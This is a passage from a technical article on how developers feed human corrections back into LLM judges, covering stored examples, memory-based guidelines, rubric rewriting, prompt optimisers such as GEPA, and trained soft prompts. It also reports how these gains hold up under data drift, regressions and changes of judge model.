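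A reason is most useful if it says how to fix the mistake. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) has people write critiques of machine-written video captions, which a model then uses to produce the final caption. It requires each critique to be accurate, mention every error and explain how to correct each one. To test these requirements separately, the researchers introduced one kind of fault at a time into good human critiques. Because the model has to produce a better caption from the critique, annotators can see when their explanation was too vague to help, a check they would not get from giving only a replacement score.

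## How are corrections put back into an evaluator's prompt?

Suppose a customer complains about being charged twice for a subscription. A support chatbot replies that a change of payment method caused the second charge and that the company will reverse one charge within five to seven business days. An LLM judge passes the reply because it answers the question, explains the cause and gives a timeline. A support expert agrees that the reply is correct but fails it for being cold, and says it should begin with reassurance and end with supportive language. The example comes from Databricks' *MemAlign*, which introduces a tool for refining judges.

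A developer can add this correction to the prompt as a solved case, turn it into a general rule, use it to rewrite the rubric, or use it to train numerical vectors placed before the text. These updates differ in which later replies they affect. A rule about upset customers should help if the next customer complains about a lost parcel, but a stored billing case may not.

### Storing the corrected case

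LangSmith, a platform for testing and monitoring LLM applications, adds corrected cases to the judge's prompt as examples and leaves the rubric unchanged. The developer first creates a slot for examples in the prompt. When a person corrects one of the judge's scores, LangSmith stores the case with the new score and any explanation, then includes it in the slot on later runs. After the correction in the customer support example, the prompt contains the customer's complaint, the chatbot's reply, the verdict "fail" and the expert's comment.

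LangChain's LangSmith includes up to five corrections as examples in the evaluator's prompt by default. If people have made more than five, it picks among them at random. With 50 corrections, the billing example has a 10% chance of being included. The selection ignores the reply being judged, so that chance is no higher when the reply is about another double charge.

LangChain's evidence that storing corrections as examples helps is indirect. *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024), which announced the feature, points out that language models learn well from a few examples. It also cites the EvalGen study as motivation, although EvalGen uses feedback to choose between checks and doesn't store corrections as examples. The announcement reports no measurement of whether judges agree better with people after receiving corrections.

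Stored corrections can also bias a judge through their labels. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a Llama 3.1 8B judge decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference. They kept the answers fixed and varied the four examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of 200 answers that the judge accepted on each of two datasets.

| Labels of the four examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
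| --- | --- | --- |
| One accept, three reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 66.0% and 61.5% |
| Three accept, one reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Mostly positive examples made the judge far too lenient, while mostly negative ones had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so negative examples first had to overcome that tendency. They tested only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the mostly positive set also had a different mix of question types. A smaller test with a single example was consistent with these results.

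This matters for corrections because people correct only mistakes. Corrections to a lenient judge are mostly "fail", like the one in the support example, while corrections to a strict judge are mostly "pass" and could make it too lenient. The experiment didn't test examples that all have the same label, but random selection will often produce such a set. If 80% of the stored corrections are fails, five chosen at random will all be fails about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). One remedy is to also store some judgments that people have confirmed. *Judge Alignment*, from the documentation of MLflow, an open-source platform that includes MemAlign, recommends at least 30% positive and 30% negative examples.

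### Choosing better examples

Developers can search for a useful set of examples instead of drawing one at random. Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, describe a method from JPMorgan Chase called distribution-preserving few-shot sampling:

1. Draw eight human-labelled cases whose labels have roughly the same proportions as the whole collection, with at least one case per label. If people passed 75% of the replies, the set contains six passes and two fails.
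2. Repeat this until there are ten candidate sets.
3. Have the judge score every set without any examples in its prompt, and keep the set on which it agrees least with people.

The last step favours sets that contain corrections. The judge got the support reply wrong, so including that reply makes a set more likely to be selected. The balanced labels limit the bias that Ahmad and colleagues found. The method is less reliable when the judge is poor to begin with, because many sets then contain plenty of errors and the choice between them is close to random.

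Kleinkop and colleagues' system for maintaining judges includes two other ways to search for examples. Simulated annealing makes small changes to the set of examples and sometimes accepts a worse set, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. A Tree-structured Parzen Estimator compares the choices made in good and bad sets and tries more of the choices common in good sets. Both methods need a score for each candidate set, so they require more calls to the judge than LangSmith's random choice.

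### Keeping a rule and the case

MemAlign stores the correction in two forms. A language model turns the expert's comment into a guideline, which might be to fail replies that don't reassure an upset customer. MemAlign also keeps the billing case itself. The judge's prompt for a new reply includes the original rubric, all the guidelines and the most similar past cases. Databricks calls the guidelines semantic memory and the cases episodic memory.

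MemAlign selects cases by similarity, so when the evaluator judges a reply about another double charge, its prompt would include both the guideline and the billing case. For a reply about a lost parcel, the prompt would include the guideline but probably not the billing case. The search adds 0.8 to 1 second to each judgment.

Databricks compared MemAlign with three automatic prompt optimisers (GEPA, SIMBA and MIPROv2), using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On ten datasets with fine-grained criteria, MemAlign learned from up to 50 examples in about 40 seconds for $0.03, while the optimisers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. On new cases, MemAlign judged whether answers were correct better than the optimisers did, and performed about equally well in the other four categories, which included safety and faithfulness to a source. Its lead was larger on the cases it had learned from, where accuracy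 often exceeded 90%, as expected given that the judge can retrieve those cases along with their correct verdicts.

The company also tested whether experts need to explain their verdicts. On one criterion, written feedback worked slightly better than labels alone when there were five or fewer examples, and the difference shrank as examples were added. The expert's comment about the cold reply therefore helps most early on, before the judge has examples of other replies that failed for the same reason.

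Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, give results from one of Databricks' own products. Genie Code writes data analysis notebooks, and nine judges each score one aspect of them from 1 to 3. Experts scored 50 notebooks and gave a short reason for each score. The company divided the notebooks into four groups, and each judge learned from three groups and scored the fourth. In Databricks' measurements, three of the nine judges improved significantly:

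| Aspect | MAE before | MAE after | Reduction | Reduction with guidelines only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Using the model | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 0.294 |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.421 | none |

These are large gains from few corrections, but some may be measured on fewer than 50 notebooks, because some aspects don't apply to every notebook. If all scores were whole numbers, the figures for missing data would fit a total error that fell from 9 points to 1 over 19 notebooks, or from 18 to 2 over 38. Nosov and colleagues also describe drawing 100 notebooks for each resample when they calculated confidence intervals, although they had only 50, which would make the intervals about 30% too narrow.

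The last column shows the results when the judges received the guidelines without any past cases. Almost every judge did worse without the cases, although Nosov and colleagues had expected them to be of little use because 50 varied notebooks might contain nothing similar to a new one. The judge of experiment logging had been accurate from the start, with an MAE of 0.062, but its MAE rose to 0.396 with the guidelines alone. A general rule can be too broad, and the cases it came from help show where it applies.

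### Learning when no one has corrected anything

A judge can also accumulate guidelines without people. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, developed a method called selective learning while evaluating for judges that compare two answers:

1. The judge compares the answers in both orders with a fixed prompt. If it picks the same answer both times, the method accepts the verdict and moves on.
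2. If the verdicts differ, a stored "meta-prompt" of general advice produces instructions for this particular case, and the judge compares the answers again.
3. The judge writes feedback on its own decision.
4. After every four such cases, a language model revises the meta-prompt in light of the feedback.

Jwa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks of answers about images. Their strictest measure, pair accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. Pair accuracy rose from 52.9% to 64.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 74.7% to 80.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. Ordinary accuracy rose less, from 62.9% to 67.6% and from 80.8% to 83.6%, respectively. The method processed 3.9 times as much text as the plain judge.

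Updating the meta-prompt after every batch, whether or not the verdicts had differed, used 10.9 times as much text. It raised ordinary accuracy on the first benchmark (to 74.5%) but slightly lowered it on the second (to 79.9%). Some of the selective method's gain comes from writing instructions for each case. On the pairs where the original verdicts had differed, a version with a fixed meta-prompt did better than the plain judge, though not as well as the version that kept updating it.

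The method can't learn from the support correction, because it uses no human verdicts. Like selection by uncertainty, it misses errors that the judge makes consistently, as Jwa and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on a capable judge. With Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, the meta-prompt often failed to produce usable instructions.

### Rewriting the rubric

Instead of adding material to the prompt, a developer can have a language model rewrite the prompt to account for the corrections. JADE and Samsung's active sampling method both do this. An early version, AutoCalibrate, comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*. It searches for the criteria C with which the judge's scores correlate best with human scores:

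C* = arg max f(ŝ(C), s)

Here s is the set of human scores, ŝ(C) is the set of scores the judge gives when using criteria C, and f is a correlation. GPT-4 serves as both the judge and the writer of the criteria:

1. **Draft.** GPT-4 sees a few human-scored cases and infers what criteria would explain the scores. It does this repeatedly with different cases, which produces 60 drafts for each aspect of a summary.
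2. **Filter.** The judge tries each draft on the labelled cases, and the method keeps those with the highest correlation.
3. **Refine.** GPT-4 receives each remaining draft with one, two or four cases on which the judge and the experts strongly disagreed. It may change the criteria, make them clearer or add a missing rule.
4. **Select.** The method tests the refined criteria and keeps the best version, which may be one of the original drafts.

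In the support example, GPT-4 would be given the cold reply along with the judge's pass and the expert's fail. It might add to the rubric that a good reply acknowledges the customer's frustration. The prompt would then no longer include the billing case itself. In the paper, GPT-4 used misjudged news summaries to revise the fluency criteria, adding that a summary should use the right format and shouldn't be a list of bullet points. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, rose from 0.62 to 0.64 with these criteria.

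Liu and colleagues also tested the method without the refinement step. The table gives average Spearman correlations with human scores.

| Task | No criteria | Drafted criteria | Refined criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring news summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| Scoring sentences written from data | 0.344 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| Detecting unsupported claims | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.703 |

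Between 60% and 75% of the improvement came from simply having criteria, since the original prompt only named the quality to score and gave the score range. The rest came from learning from the judge's errors. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the method selects criteria by their results on the labelled cases and the description of the experiments mentions no separate test set.

### Searching through many versions of a prompt

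AutoCalibrate makes one round of refinements. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a longer search that keeps a pool of competing prompts. To refine a judge, it works as follows:

1. Divide the human-labelled cases into a feedback set and a selection set, and test the original prompt on the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool and run the judge on a small batch from the feedback set.
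3. Show a language model the prompt, the judge's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, and have it propose a better prompt.
4. Test the new prompt on the same batch. If it does better than the old one, add it to the pool and test it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

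The way GEPA chooses a prompt in step 2 keeps unusual ideas in the search. Suppose the selection set has five cases, with the support reply as the fifth. Prompt A gets the first four right. Prompt B gets the first two and the support reply right. Prompt C gets only the first right, and GEPA drops it because A does at least as well on every case. GEPA then counts the cases on which each remaining prompt matches the best result so far. A has four and B has three, so GEPA chooses A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. A search that always continued from the most accurate prompt would not choose B and might never produce a prompt that accounts for reassurance.

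GEPA can use an expert's explanation of why the support reply failed as written feedback. With only a label, the language model has to infer the reason. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning with GRPO by an average of 6% on six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. But none of the tasks, which included maths and answering complex questions, involved judging model outputs.

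The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One prompt grew from a single sentence asking for a search query into about a page of advice, including a sample query about the population of Madeira in 2011. A judge's rubric could also pick up irrelevant details from particular corrections, such as a mention of payment methods in a rubric for tone.

SIMBA, another optimiser, is part of DSPy, a library for building and improving LLM applications. It runs the system several times on a small batch and picks the cases whose results vary most between runs. It then either adds a successful attempt to the prompt as an example or has a language model compare good and bad attempts and write a rule. It tests the new prompts and continues from the better ones. For the support reply, SIMBA could learn from a run in which the judge noticed the cold tone. If the judge passes the reply every time, SIMBA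 has no good attempt to compare with the bad ones. Selecting cases by uncertainty has the same weakness.

Rubric synthesis is more direct. In the version Kleinkop and colleagues tested, a stronger model examines the judge's errors and rewrites the rubric. The support correction would change the rubric's description of what a passing reply contains. Because the stronger model sees the human scores, it can learn from an error that the judge makes every time. Kleinkop and colleagues found that no optimiser worked best in every setting.

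### Rubrics for judging images

Prompt optimisers learn most from seeing several errors at once, which is difficult when each case contains an image. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* that models reason much less well about images when a prompt contains more than five to ten of them. Their method, developed at Meta, gives the optimiser written descriptions of the images instead. A general description may omit the flaw that matters, such as a distorted hand, so the method also optimises the prompt that produces the descriptions.

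The method first tries several description prompts. With each, the optimiser reads descriptions of misjudged images and proposes a new judge prompt. The score of description prompt q is the resulting reduction in the judge's error:

score(q; p) = (1/n) × Σ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ; p), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ; p′), yᵢ) ]

where p is the old judge prompt, p′ is the one proposed after reading the descriptions, f(xᵢ; p) is the judge's verdict on image i, yᵢ is the human label, and ℓ measures the error. Suppose the judge misjudges all ten images in a batch with the old prompt. If it gets six right after one set of descriptions and three right after another, and each error counts as 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The method keeps the better description prompt, uses it to update the judge prompt, and begins another round.

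Pan and colleagues optimised the prompts on 100 to 200 labelled images from each of four datasets and tested the results on separate images. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the prompts in up to five rounds. The table shows macro F1, an average that weights every label equally, before and after optimisation.

| Task | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe images | 0.65 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.83 | 0.65 → 0.89 |
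| Naturalness, 1–7 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Match with a text, yes or no | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Match with a text, 1–7 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.32 |

All three judges improved on all four tasks, though their scores on the seven-point scales remained low. The method's advantage over other prompt optimisers was often small. On unsafe images, the best competing method was 0.02 behind for Qwen and Scout, and 0.17 for Maverick. On naturalness, the Qwen judge was more accurate with TextGrad, a competing optimiser (22%), than with this method (14%).

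Optimising the descriptions helped. The Scout judge's F1 on unsafe images was 0.81 with the full method, compared with 0.73 in the same test with a fixed request to describe the image in detail. But as with AutoCalibrate, the original prompts were only a sentence or two long, so much of the gain may come from writing a proper rubric for the first time.

Pan and colleagues also told the optimiser to make the smallest change that would correct the errors and never to copy real cases into the prompt. These instructions guarded against the kind of detail that entered GEPA's prompt about Madeira. The new rubric for naturalness described all seven scores and included an instruction for the judge to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when uncertain.

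### Training vectors instead of words

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adds a few extra vectors in front of the prompt and trains them, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The input becomes

(p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are the vectors for the actual prompt and p₁ to pₘ are the trained ones. These don't need to correspond to any words. Training adjusts them to make the human scores more likely:

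L(P) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ, P)

Here P is the set of trained vectors, x is the prompt, y is the human score as text, and θ is the set of fixed weights. The support correction would become one more training case with the label "fail". The expert's explanation would have no effect, because the method learns only from scores.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations with e-commerce chatbots. The researchers trained 32 vectors for each combination of four small open models and three qualities: bias, toxicity and personalisation. Training used 9,615 chatbot replies, each scored by three people. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per vector, so each set of 32 vectors required training 131,072 numbers instead of about eight billion.

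Agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 1,941 separate replies, improved in all 12 combinations. The trained Qwen 3.5 9B judge did better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities. That comparison favours Qwen, because it had learned from thousands of human scores while the GPT judges received only a short rubric.

Much of the improvement came from correcting a misunderstanding of the scale. On toxicity, a score of 5 meant a completely polite reply, but Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the scale, and its alpha was −0.539. Training the vectors with the short rubric raised alpha to about 0.75. Replacing the short rubric with the instructions given to the human annotators raised it to 0.644 without any training, so a better prompt alone achieved most of the gain for this judge.

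Vectors trained on chatbot replies also improved all four toxicity judges' agreement with human scores on ToxiGen, a collection of isolated statements, although the best alpha was only 0.619. The Qwen 9B judge worked just as well when Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric, so its vectors must have captured both the task itself and adjustments to the scale.

The main practical limitation is that developers need access to the model's internal calculations to train the vectors, and a way to feed the vectors into the model afterwards, which services that accept only text don't allow. The vectors are also specific to one model, so a developer who changes the judge has to train new ones, whereas a written rubric can at least be tried on the new model.

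### Examples against instructions

Jang and Silavong compared both kinds of update on the same data. They used GPT-4o to judge four collections of outputs from JPMorgan Chase's own systems, such as topic labels for banking conversations and answers to users' questions. Each collection had between 100 and 1,250 cases. They rewrote the instructions with two libraries, DSPy and AdalFlow. DSPy generates candidate instructions and examples and searches for the best combination, while AdalFlow has a model criticise each judgment and revise the prompt in response.

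The company reports that rewriting the instructions alone improved agreement with people by an average of 27%, adding examples with its own sampling method improved it by 56%, and doing both improved it by 64%. These percentages are relative to the original agreement, so they can be very large when it was close to zero. On one criterion, for example, the correlation rose from 0.045 to 0.272, an improvement of about 500%. Averages of the actual scores show the change more clearly. They cover 11 criteria, two measured by F1 and nine by correlation.

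| Update | DSPy | AdalFlow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Instructions only | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Instructions and examples, both chosen by the library | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Examples only, chosen by the company's method | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Instructions from the library, examples from the company's method | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Examples helped more than rewritten instructions with both DSPy and AdalFlow, and adding new instructions to the examples gained only another 0.02. The company's method was also 2.2 times as fast as DSPy and 5.1 times as fast as AdalFlow. Neither kind of update helped much when the judge had to check long search results, which averaged 6,100 tokens per case.

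The number of corrections also seems to matter. Jang and Silavong tested the methods on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. With 30 training cases, examples raised accuracy on knowledge questions from 36.1% to 56.5%. With six training cases each, examples didn't change accuracy on coding and lowered it on maths from 40.0% to 33.3%, though the test sets for these two subjects had fewer than 30 cases. Rewriting the instructions alone didn't change accuracy in any subject.

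In Databricks' notebook experiment, guidelines likewise worked poorly without past cases. Both results come from companies testing their own methods, but they are plausible because someone writing a rule has to guess how far it extends, while a case shows at least one place where it applies. The evidence doesn't show that examples always work better than written instructions. The label-balanced method had an advantage in how it chose its examples, and a library that rewrote instructions better might have narrowed the gap.

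### When corrections contradict one another

Suppose a second expert fails another support reply because it apologises for three sentences before answering the question. This correction may be compatible with the first, since a reply could briefly reassure the customer and then answer the question. But the rules drawn from the two corrections might conflict, with the first requiring more reassurance and the second requiring less.

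| Update | What the support correction becomes | Human labels used | Main cost | Can a developer read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored examples | A solved case | Usually 20–50 (Jang and Silavong) | A longer prompt for every judgment | Yes |
| Memory | A guideline and a case | About 50 (Databricks) | Up to a second more per judgment | Yes |
| Rewritten rubric | A changed or added criterion | 100–200 per task (Pan and colleagues) | Many test runs before each update | Yes |
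| Trained vectors | A small change to thousands of numbers | 9,615 replies (Janusko and colleagues) | Training, and a model that allows it | No |

When corrections are stored as examples, the prompt may include both cases, and the judge has to infer what distinguishes them. The experts' explanations make this easier. But if the prompt has room for only some of the corrections, it may include the first case in one evaluation and the second in another, and the judge's standard will shift accordingly.

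Storing guidelines in memory makes conflicts between them easier to see but also longer-lasting. MemAlign includes every guideline in every prompt, so two incompatible guidelines will both affect all later judgments until a developer notices the conflict and deletes or replaces one. MemAlign also updates its memory when users remove outdated feedback, which helps when a company changes its policy.

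A model that rewrites the rubric can reconcile the two corrections, for example by asking for one sentence of reassurance, but it can also remove the first rule while adding the second. The new rubric would look coherent, so a developer might not notice the loss without comparing versions or testing the judge on the first case again. GEPA's selection set offers some protection if it includes a case like the first, but GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score, so it may choose one that fixes two errors and introduces another.

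Developers cannot meaningfully inspect trained vectors. When scores contradict each other, training settles on the compromise with the lowest total loss. With thousands of scores, a few mistaken ones will probably have little influence, but so will a single correct one that reflects a new policy.

If the experts don't agree on a standard, none of these updates can supply one. In Databricks' notebook test, the experts disagreed most about data exploration, and the MAE of the judge for that criterion rose from 0.407 to about 0.54 after it learned from their corrections, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. Nosov and colleagues suspect that the disputed notebooks in the judge's memory caused the increase, because this was the only judge that may have done better without past cases.

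## Do the gains last when the data, the model or the task changes?

A refined evaluator usually keeps part of its advantage on new material, but it can do worse than the evaluator it replaced. Another round of refinement often restores much of the gain, provided people have scored some of the new cases. In the most direct test, Kleinkop and colleagues refined judges repeatedly and then abruptly changed the conversations the judges had to score.

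### A sudden change in the conversations

The experiment used 600 German and English conversations with e-commerce chatbots. People scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the average of three people's scores counted as the correct score. In each run, a judge scored a stream of 500 conversation turns. One judge ran on GPT-5.4-nano and the other on Gemma 4, an open model. Each started with a simple prompt that an LLM wrote from a description of the criteria.

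Kleinkop and colleagues divide the upkeep of a judge into four decisions:

1. When to update the prompt. The system follows the fixed schedule described earlier or waits until the judge's recent error reaches a threshold.
2. Which method to use. The researchers tried GEPA, SIMBA, rubric synthesis and two ways of searching for examples, alone and in sequence.
3. Which records to learn from. By default, the method writes new prompts using the turns since the last update and compares them on the batch before that.
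4. How to change the prompt. In rubric synthesis, for instance, GPT-5.4 writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The system tests these and the old prompt on a small batch and keeps the best.

To produce judge drift, the researchers changed the distribution of human scores after turn 214. Scheduled updates came after turns 163 and 265, so the judge had to score 51 of the new turns with a prompt based on the old ones. The researchers compared each refined judge with the same model using its original prompt:

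improvement = 100 × (MAE of original prompt − MAE of refined prompt) / MAE of original prompt

If the original prompt is off by 0.8 points on average and the refined one by 0.4, the improvement is 50%. A negative figure means the refined prompt did worse than the original. The table gives the median improvement over three runs on "Low-First" streams. "Medium" and "large" refer to how many cases and test runs a method uses.

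| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next update | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, medium rubric synthesis | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT, GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| GPT, GEPA then example selection | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma, large rubric synthesis | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma, medium SIMBA | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
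| Gemma, large example selection | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

With the GPT judge, medium rubric synthesis had the largest advantage before the shift and lost all of it just afterwards. GEPA followed by example selection started slightly lower but stayed ahead of the original prompt throughout. Most of that stability seems to come from the examples, since GEPA alone fell to 1.1%. With the Gemma judge, the performance of example selection alone barely changed after the shift. These are medians of only three runs, but they fit Databricks' finding that written guidelines worked poorly without the cases they were based on.

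The reversal came partly from the original prompt, which suited the new conversations better than the earlier ones. The GPT figures imply that its error fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.6. But the refined judge's error also rose, from 0.37 to 0.66. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this consistent with a rubric that had become too specialised, though they didn't test that explanation.

The results were much worse on a second kind of stream, "Split". There, medium rubric synthesis went from 55.2% better than the original prompt to 77.7% worse, and the next scheduled update worsened that to 106.4%. Over the whole stream, the judge would have been slightly more accurate if it had kept its original prompt.

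The default choice of records may explain why that update failed. After turn 265, the system wrote new prompts using turns 164 to 265, half of them from before the shift. It then compared the prompts on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so it chose a prompt for its accuracy on a kind of conversation that had stopped arriving. For the last update, after turn 417, the system wrote prompts using only conversations from after the shift and compared them on a batch in which half the conversations were from after the shift. The judge's error was then 35.8% lower than with the original prompt.

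On a third kind of stream, called "Easy", the advantage of medium rubric synthesis instead grew from 1.3% to 27.4% immediately after the shift.

### When to update, and with what

A fixed schedule can leave a judge with an outdated prompt for a long time, so Kleinkop and colleagues tested a rule that starts an update when the judge's error over its last 20 or 50 scored turns reaches 0.4 or 0.6. The most sensitive version (20 turns and 0.4) worked best. Compared with the fixed schedule, it lowered the MAE over the whole Low-First stream from 0.53 to 0.47 with rubric synthesis and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA, although another table in the paper gives 0.55 for GEPA on the fixed schedule. The least sensitive version (50 turns and 0.6) did slightly worse than the fixed schedule with rubric synthesis.

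The sensitive rule also triggered the most updates. Its threshold of 0.4 was close to the refined judges' error before the shift, so it could start an update when nothing had changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better timing and how much from updating more often.

The most token-efficient method also depended on the judge model. Of 23 configurations, only small and medium rubric synthesis were efficient for both judges, meaning that no other configuration had a lower error with the same number of tokens or fewer. The GPT judge reached its lowest error, about 0.48, with SIMBA followed by rubric synthesis, while Gemma reached its lowest, about 0.50, with medium SIMBA. A larger version of SIMBA used 26.3 million tokens instead of 18.7 million without reducing the error further. A developer who switches judge models should therefore compare the methods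 again.

These results all come from one dataset, with three repetitions per condition, and the researchers tested the error threshold only with the GPT judge on Low-First streams. Real feedback would also be sparser, slower and less reliable. If people score only one turn in 100, a window of 20 scored turns covers 2,000 turns, four times the length of the experiment.

Drift can also be slow or absent. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that screens machine-written explanations of recommendations. Each week, people rated about 300 explanations, drawn disproportionately from newer catalogue items, where drift seemed most likely. Throughout a large online trial, the judge's agreement with people stayed within the accepted range, so the developers never had to retune it. That range widens when the human raters disagree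 more with each other, which avoids blaming the judge for hard cases but could hide some drift. The weekly reviews also kept finding failure modes that needed rubric changes even though they barely affected agreement.

### Repairs that break other cases

An update can cause regressions even when the incoming cases stay the same. Suppose it repairs R errors and breaks G cases that the evaluator used to judge correctly. The accuracy figure reflects only the net change, while the total number of changed outcomes, called churn, may be far larger:

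net change = R − G
churn = R + G

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted the answers that became right and those that became wrong after GPT-5 rewrote prompts for tasks such as legal classification and maths. On 49 test questions about hearsay, one model's new prompt corrected eight answers and made nine others wrong, so the number of correct answers fell by only one although more than a third of the outcomes had changed. On a set of general-knowledge questions, 54 outcomes changed for a net gain of eight. Some of these changes were random, because a few outcomes changed even when the researchers reran the same prompt. None of the tasks involved judging model outputs, but rewriting a judge's prompt could also correct some judgements and make others wrong.

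Scores on the cases used for tuning also overstated the improvement. Across 17 rewritten prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to give feedback and choose the prompt, but by 5.2 points on separate test cases. In another check, Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser the test cases as feedback. Accuracy on those cases reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the optimiser did not receive them.

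Telling the optimiser which cases its previous edit had fixed or broken reduced the number of outcomes that changed per round, from 5.2 to 3.1 on the hearsay task. But test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without this information.

It may also help to show the optimiser cases that already work. *HERO* (2026), which studies prompts for writing programs, found that updates repaired 2.23 cases for every one they broke when the feedback included both successes and failures, compared with 1.91 when it included only failures. This is another reason to store confirmed verdicts alongside corrections.

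The danger also exists without automatic optimisers. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general advice to the prompts of two small open models. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every automatic check on two tasks: extracting data in a strict format and answering questions from given sources.

| Model and task | Original prompt | With generic rules | With a fuller system prompt |
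| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, answering from sources | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, answering from sources | 19 | 22 | 16 |

The rules that greatly improved Qwen's extraction ruined most of its answers from sources. A developer who tested only extraction would have adopted them. Llama's answers from sources changed in only three cases each way, which may be due to chance. The experiment is small, with one run per case, but the largest drop, from 26 to 9, is hard to attribute to chance. Commey wrote the prompts, the tasks and the checks, and templates supplied a third of the extraction cases and half of the cases that required answers from sources.

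Some regressions come from unreadable outputs rather than worse judgment. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) found that optimised prompts led to many more missing citations on HotpotQA, a test of multi-step questions, but 98.4% of the new violations were outputs with no readable answer in the required format. Such outputs rose from 0.7% to 29.5% of the total. Among outputs that a program could read, the regressions were small. LLM evaluators usually have to return their scores in a fixed format too, so developers should count unreadable outputs separately from wrong verdicts. A longer output limit or a stricter format instruction may be enough to fix unreadable outputs.

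### A test set that grows with each repair

One defence against regressions is to keep every corrected case and rerun them all after each change. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) built a tool that does this for prompts that moderate online comments, a task close to judging. The tool suggests comments that the current prompt may handle badly. When the user finds a wrong decision and explains it, the tool generates similar comments for the user to label, adds them all to the test set and suggests a revised prompt. It then runs the revised prompt on the whole test set so the user can see what the change fixed or broke.

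To test the tool over several rounds, the researchers replaced the users with eight sets of fixed moderation rules. One set, for example, rejected any profanity, while another tolerated harsh language but not threats. They measured accuracy on real comments that had played no part in the refinement:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
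| Accuracy | 40.8% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

The first round brought most of the gain, as with most of the fine-tuned judges discussed earlier, and progress stopped after the seventh. The gains held on new comments, but the final accuracy was still low for a yes-or-no decision. In a separate one-round test, leaving out the explanations and the similar comments cut the improvement from about ten points to 2.5, so the system learned little from a wrong decision alone that it could apply to other comments.

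Lee and Kahng also had 16 students write moderation prompts. Decisions from prompts written with the tool matched the students' own labels with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for prompts written in a plain editor. But the plain editor lacked generated comments and suggested revisions as well as reruns, so the study can't show how much the reruns contributed.

By default, Kleinkop and colleagues' system uses only the two most recent batches, so it can't detect regressions on older cases. A growing test set that keeps every case would detect them, but after a shift it would contain many old cases and few new ones, so a prompt could score well on it while failing on current material. Reporting accuracy separately for old and recent cases would reveal either problem.

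### When the judge model changes

Companies that offer models online sometimes update them without notice. Mitra and Mahmud cite an earlier study of toxicity detection in which such updates broke 10.9% of individual predictions. A prompt refined for one version may not suit the next.

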